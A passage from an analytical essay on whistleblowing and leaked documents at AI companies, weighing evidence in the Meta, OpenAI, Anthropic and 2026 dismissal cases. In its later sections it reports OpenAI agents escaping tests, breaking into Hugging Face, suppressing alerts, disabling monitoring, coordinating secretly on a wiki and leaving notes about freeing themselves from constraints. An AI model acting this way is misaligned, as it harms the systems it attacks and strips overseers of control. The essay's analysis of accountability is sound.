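More records came out in January 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. Reuters reported that the state had obtained messages in which employees said they had pushed for parental controls on the chatbots and that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta replied that the state had cherry-picked messages, and that the records showed he wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. As with the ranking decision of April 2020, readers had only his colleagues' account of his decision.

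### OpenAI's agreements with its staff

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed the exit agreement that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign at the risk of losing their equity. The agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take back equity.

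This is the clearest case of a document casting doubt on a public statement by an AI developer's executive. However, Altman may have signed without reading, so his signature shows only that he could have known. The judge in the Meta investors' case reasoned similarly about the Instagram research.

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. According to *The Washington Post*, which obtained their letter, they said the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. No enforcement action over the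 complaint is publicly known.

The complaint avoided most of the difficulties that Haugen's lawyers faced in arguing that Facebook had misled investors. An agreement that blocks people from going to the SEC is itself a violation, so a lawyer can compare its wording with the rule. Employees also received these papers when they left, so they didn't have to search the company's systems, and disclosing a severance clause would not help anyone build a weapon. But the papers contained nothing about whether OpenAI's models were safe.

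The open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff the month before had addressed that gap. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but gave no examples (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers*, 2024). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compared them with Haugen and described a cycle in which a company sets up a safety team, loses interest and cuts its funding until some of the idealists speak out. The signatories' readers had to trust that the information existed, without the kind of internal team papers that let Haugen's readers check such a story.

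### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner had worked on the "superalignment" team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. He gave his side in a long podcast interview that June, and Mowshowitz qualifies the details in *OpenAI #8* with "at least according to Leopold".

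His account concerns two documents. In the first, a 2023 internal memo, he argued that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its technology. He said he sent it to some board members after a serious security incident, and that HR gave him a warning for doing so. The second was a set of ideas about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because Altman said similar things in public.

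OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. The newspaper reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public. That supports Aschenbrenner's general point about security. But OpenAI said it had dealt with that breach before he joined, and he described an incident that followed his memo, so they may have been talking about different events.

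Neither document is public. Anyone who could read the second could judge fairly quickly whether the disputed line revealed anything confidential, and the first would at least show when he gave his warning. The dismissal did little lasting damage to his career, since he soon published a widely read series of essays on AI and started an investment fund.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon had no documents but reached a far larger audience than any other AI insider here. On 8 September 2026 the 27-year-old, who worked on the first and largest stage of training at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator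 Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development.

Coxon made two claims that need different evidence. One was that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, confirmed this the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A senior employee's public statement serves much the same purpose as an authenticated memo, though it is evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believe and not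 of the actual chance of extinction.

Coxon's other claim, that the companies are irresponsible, is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. He did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a test result or breaking a rule. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do. No internal document could prove that prediction, so the lack of documents weakened his case less than it would have weakened Haugen's.

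He had also given up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before they would have begun to vest. He still owned equity in OpenAI, a rival that could benefit from damage to Anthropic, but he had criticised both companies equally. The timing helped him, as it had helped Haugen, because that summer both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, within roughly a week of each other, that models of theirs had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems.

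Sophie Zhang had firsthand documents in 2021 and drew a fraction of that attention. Her case and Coxon's suggest that documents matter much more for withstanding a denial than for reaching many people, and Coxon's employer barely denied anything.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three people for violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Riley (2026) noted in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* that the company did not indicate what kind of information was involved.

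The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak worked on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. He was also METR's technical contact at OpenAI when METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, was also involved in that investigation, and was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang helped lead the programme that prepared safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

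A week after the first report, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In the letter and in separate posts on X, each described what the company had told them.

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer | Records that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written | His messages to METR, and the policies in force on those dates |
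| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared intellectual property, removed sensitive details first, and kept his managers informed | The material he sent, and his exchanges with managers and board members |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She still had access from earlier recruiting work, opened one message by accident and reported it within minutes | Access logs, and her requests to have the access removed |

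Korbak said that OpenAI told him this only verbally, gave no details of what he had said to METR or when, and had a security guard walk him out of the building.

They also denied being the source of a 1 September article in *The Information* about techniques that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They wrote that they did not know who the source was, and that the article had undermined their own work on limits between companies. They mentioned rumours inside OpenAI about "a shared board-level memo". They said the company had never raised this with them, so they could not respond to what they believed was a mistaken assumption.

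OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and that its work required a high degree of trust. It also gave reporters an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to let outside auditors into the company, keep models open to monitoring, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

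The company was a little more specific in private statements to reporters, though these are not fully consistent. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said that the mishandling "went beyond" the three researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests this work was at least part of the complaint, as Korbak says the company told him. METR declined to comment.

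OpenAI has not published the rules it says the three researchers broke, the information involved, the names of anyone who received it or the findings of its investigation. It also has not said whether it believes any of them shared a memo meant for the board. The researchers have not released their messages either, and doing so might breach the same policies. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but those reasons don't explain as well why it gave the researchers themselves nothing in writing, if their account is accurate. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to send them its specific concerns.

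Both sides could be telling most of the truth. A researcher can break an information rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Aschenbrenner also says he lost his job after sending safety material to outsiders. The similarity could mean that OpenAI punishes staff for outside contact, or that its safety staff often share more than the rules allow.

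The three researchers' main warning was that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow what auditors could see. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the evaluators it signed up in November. But the auditors' access fell short of Altman's promise, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found. No public evidence shows that the dismissals caused this shortfall.

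### The cases side by side

| Case | Document | Who received it | Did the company confirm it? | What followed for the insider | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen, 2021 | About 22,000 pages | SEC, Congress, journalists | Yes, in practice, and it published two slide decks itself | Fame, and no lawsuit from Facebook | Much of the text, once the archive opened in 2023 |
| OpenAI staff agreements, 2024 | Exit agreements and equity papers | Journalists; a complaint also went to the SEC | Yes, and it apologised for the terms | The complainants stayed anonymous | The wording of the agreements |
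| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A security memo and a planning document | The memo went to some board members, the other to three outside researchers | It acknowledged his concerns but disputed his account | Dismissal, then success elsewhere | Almost nothing in either document |
| Meta chatbot rules, 2025 | More than 200 pages of standards | Reuters | Yes, and it deleted some passages | Unknown | Quoted rules, and the chatbots themselves |
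| Coxon, September 2026 | None | The public | A senior colleague confirmed part of what he said | He gave up his Anthropic equity | His colleagues' stated beliefs |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 | Unknown | Disputed | It confirmed only that sensitive information was involved | Dismissal | The two sides' public statements |

In the two AI cases where readers could see the wording, the documents were company rules and contracts. Publishing them posed little risk of helping someone cause harm, and the companies could hardly disown them. None of these insiders has published an internal test showing that a model was more dangerous than its developer had admitted.

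### When a company admits the danger

Much of the strength of Haugen's case came from the contrast between Facebook's public reassurances and its own research. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, often say alarming things about their products before anyone can leak them. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

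Under Bayes' rule, a leak that matches a company's public statements is weak evidence about its honesty. Suppose a company says in public that there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and someone leaks a memo in which its researchers give the same figure. Such a memo is about as likely to exist at an honest company as at a dishonest one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and readers have little reason to change their opinion of the company's honesty. A memo with a figure of 40 percent would be more likely to exist at a dishonest company, and would give readers a reason to trust the company less.

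A company can be frank about the danger of AI in general and still mislead people about its own precautions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of roughly this on 16 November 2026, when he sued over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the state, OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

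Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. This resembles the comparisons Haugen's lawyers drew, but it relies on an admission to the authorities instead of a leaked document. The difference is less conclusive than it seems, because OpenAI may have found some of the incidents after its last public report, or given investigators some that it thought too minor to publish. It has much more to explain if it already knew of them all when it announced 27.

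OpenAI answered that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesman said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. The record partly supports him, because Bonta relied on a report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Facebook volunteered nothing comparable about cross-check in 2021.

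Voluntary disclosure can also be selective. Richard Blumenthal, who had questioned Haugen in 2021, wrote to OpenAI in September 2026 about METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face attack. His letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms and given the reviewers data from only one week. The reviewers called their investigation "brief". Later, outside researchers found OpenAI's agents coordinating with one another on a dormant German wiki. A review limited to one week could easily miss such activity even if no one had falsified a record.

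Hugging Face, the victim in this case, kept its own records, which gave outsiders an advantage that Haugen's readers lacked. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's count of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent. People hurt by Instagram had no log of what its ranking system had done to them. If an AI system damages another company's computers, that company can corroborate or contradict the developer's account without an insider's help, but it cannot show what the developer's managers knew beforehand.

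The agents also left records. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* describes notes that an agent wrote for future versions of itself. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve every note. According to a Reuters report they cited, some were about how to "free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints". The notes are good evidence of how the agent behaved, but to prove that OpenAI concealed the danger, the states would need to show that an employee had read them and when.

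In other respects, a company's openness helps its critics. OpenAI had said for years that AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, so nobody needs a leak to prove that it knew. Bonta uses those warnings to argue that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. The remaining question is whether the company took the precautions it described. An email about a skipped test would therefore be more damaging to a company that has called its technology potentially catastrophic than to one that has called it harmless.

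The comparison does not apply equally to every AI company or every danger. Meta's chatbot rules caused the older kind of scandal, because the company had not told parents that its standards allowed romantic conversations with children. Florida is suing OpenAI, alleging that it misrepresented ChatGPT's dangers to users, including vulnerable people whom the Florida Attorney General says the chatbot encouraged into suicide. Parents would not learn about either risk from talk of human extinction.

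So far, most of the 2026 evidence about OpenAI's agents has come from the company, its victims, reporters and outside researchers. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over similar incidents. The opening of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports for those incidents. If these cases reach discovery, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' internal records, as the states did with Meta. California has already tried to get OpenAI's records by subpoena. It says OpenAI sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A dated internal list of those incidents would show whether OpenAI knew of more than 27 when it announced that number.
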